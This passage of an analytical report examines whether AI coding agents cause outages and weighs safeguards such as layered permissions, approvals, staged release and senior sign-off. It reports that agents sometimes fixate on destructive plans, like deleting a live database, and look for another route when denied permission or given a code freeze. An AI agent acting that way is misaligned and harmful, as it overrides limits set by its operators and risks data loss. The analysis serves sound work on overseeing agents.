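Suppose a company has 12 severe incidents in a year and nine involve AI-assisted changes. If half of all its changes are AI-assisted, those changes cause incidents at three times the rate of the others. If 90% are AI-assisted, about the share at the company that He and colleagues followed, they cause incidents at a third of the rate of the others. The incident reports would be the same in either case. A fair comparison would also have to match changes by size and by the system they affect, because engineers may give agents easier work.

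Amazon says it has "not seen compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has provided no data that would let outsiders check this. The statement may be true, but a company can also lack such evidence because it hasn't recorded which changes involved AI.

News coverage adds another distortion. Few people outside AWS would normally have heard about a failed cost calculator in one region, but this failure became news because of Kiro. Quinn, who writes about AWS for a living, can't recall the company ever publishing a post to correct coverage of a routine outage, yet it published two such posts about AI in three weeks (*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, 2026). Journalists' interest in AI makes failures involving it more visible, while companies' reluctance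 to blame their own tools could hide others, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Incident reports also omit the disasters that somebody prevented. If an engineer rejects an agent's plan to delete a database, there is no outage and usually no report. The reports could therefore make human approval look useless even if it stopped nine bad actions out of ten.

### What the published limits can do

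These cases still help to identify the failure that each safeguard is supposed to prevent, and some that it can't.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| More review for critical systems | A bad change with a large blast radius | Reviewers' time and slower releases | No published effect on incidents at Amazon |
| Read-only access | An agent deletes data or makes a harmful repair | A person has to carry out every repair | Prevents direct changes if set up correctly, but not bad advice |
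| Narrow permissions for each agent | An agent acts with an engineer's broad access | Set-up work and blocked tasks | Amazon's description, without measurements |
| Approval before each repair | A person could have recognised a harmful plan | Delay, and approvers who stop reading | Untested in live operations; experiments on automation bias give reasons for doubt |
| Staged release | A new fault reaches every user at once | Slower delivery | Useful for faults that appear early; missed by design if a fault needs heavy load |
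| Automatic rollback | A bad release stays in place | Loss of other people's changes | Rollback alone didn't end Microsoft's outage |
| Spending limit | A runaway bill | Interrupted work | None published, though a hard limit caps the loss |

Amazon has given the most detailed account of permissions for agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports an interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security. Amazon gives every agent its own identity and applies three layers of policy to it. Fixed guardrails forbid destructive actions, a second policy caps what a given agent may ever do, and a third, created for each task, narrows those permissions to what the task requires.

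Suppose an engineer at the online shop can change the gift-card page and also delete the payments database. An agent working for her with only its own permissions might be able to edit the page and read the payment logs. If the policy for the task accidentally included deletion, the other two layers should still block it. But the people or programs that set each layer can make mistakes, and the Cost Explorer outage began with a permission that somebody had set wrongly. Strict limits also hinder legitimate work, and employees want powerful agents with broad access.

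Brandwine also describes agents becoming fixated on one destructive plan. An agent upgrading a database may settle on deleting and recreating it. If someone tells it that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. He says Amazon gets "dramatically better results" by explaining that the action would harm the live service. He gives no figures, and an explanation, like Lemkin's code freeze, is only an instruction, which an agent can ignore. A hard permission limit has to block other ways of doing the same thing as well as the obvious command.

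Separate identities also let Amazon's logs record that an agent did something on Eric's behalf, rather than that Eric did it. Such a record could settle much of a dispute like the one about Kiro. Amazon holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for any outage it causes, and hopes this will make people think harder about how they use agents. It may, but when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, this had no significant effect on the pilots' errors.

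### When people approve too often

Brandwine doubts that asking people to approve each action will work for long. He says they do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, miss a real emergency. AWS sells agents and would benefit if customers required fewer approvals. Brandwine cites no measurements from software teams, but his view agrees with the older research on false alarms and automation bias.

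This is compatible with the peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the Cost Explorer outage, if approvals are rare. A colleague who reviews one request for production access a week has time to ask what it is for, while one who sees a hundred routine restarts a day will probably start approving them without checking. A team could let an agent restart programs without approval but still require it for actions that can't be reversed. The sign-off rule is another reason to do this.

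### Staged release and rollback

A staged release might have limited Amazon's six-hour retail outage, if the faulty deployment would also have failed for the first 1% of shoppers. Amazon hasn't explained publicly how it released that code. A staged release can miss a defect like Microsoft's, because the July update could run without trouble on every server until hardware and traffic changed months later. To catch such a fault, engineers have to test at loads they don't yet have, which is expensive and works only if they guess the right conditions.

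Rollback works best soon after a bad change. By November, the faulty update at Microsoft was four months old, and rolling back the code alone wasn't enough. Engineers had to disconnect servers in batches, apply a correction and restart them before putting them back into use. Rolling back code also can't restore deleted data, so a team needs backups too. An agent with permission to delete a live database should therefore not be able to delete that database's backups.

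### Rules in open-source projects and in law

Some open-source projects restrict AI by specifying who is responsible for a contribution. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may use AI assistants, but only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit the code. That person also takes responsibility for reviewing it. The rule makes someone accountable for the code and requires them to read it carefully, though they can easily add the line without doing so.

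Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, went further and banned AI-written contributions in 2024. The ban spares volunteers the work of reviewing such code, but it also excludes good contributions, and maintainers have no reliable way to detect violations. Neither project has reported a controlled test of its rule's effect on defects.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Most tools for reviewing code or diagnosing incidents are probably not high-risk under the law, although one that controls a safety component of an electricity network, for example, might be. Awareness alone may not prevent errors, since training flight crews about automation bias did not reduce their errors of omission.

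### Can senior engineers sign off everything?

The rule that the Financial Times reported would have concentrated a lot of work on a few people. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight other developers, who each submit 21 pull requests a month, as developers did in early 2025 at the company that He and colleagues followed. If each sign-off takes 15 minutes, the team's sign-offs would take 42 hours a month, or 21 for each senior engineer.

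By April 2026, developers at that company were each submitting about 44 pull requests a month, and the median pull request had grown by about three-quarters. If reading time grows in proportion to size, each sign-off takes 26 minutes, and the two senior engineers each spend about 76 hours of a 160-hour month on sign-offs. If one of them leaves, the other has 153 hours of sign-offs and almost no time for anything else.

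Waiting times grow faster than the workload. Suppose each senior engineer sets aside 80 hours a month for sign-offs. In the standard model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, the average pull request waits about five minutes of review time under the original workload. Under the larger workload, it waits about eight hours of review time, or two working days if the engineer reviews for four hours a day. The easiest way for senior engineers to shorten the queue is to read less, but then the sign-off provides very little protection.

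Limiting the rule to AI-assisted changes would save little work where nearly every change is AI-assisted. It would also give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI, since anyone who admitted it would have to wait.

Amazon's critics argue that it has been cutting the staff it needs for more review. Quinn makes this point about mandatory peer review, and PC Gamer quotes a longtime employee who calls a growing workload "untenable". Amazon disputes that job cuts caused more outages. It has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, but Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the total doesn't show how many experienced reviewers left.

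Senior sign-off becomes practical if a team reserves it for the riskiest changes. For the example team, the riskiest tenth of 352 monthly pull requests is about 35. If the two senior engineers split these and spent an hour on each, they would each spend about 18 hours a month, less than when they signed off everything at the lower volume. At Meta, though, more than half of the changes that caused severe incidents fell outside the tenth rated riskiest, and a team with a less accurate risk score would miss more.
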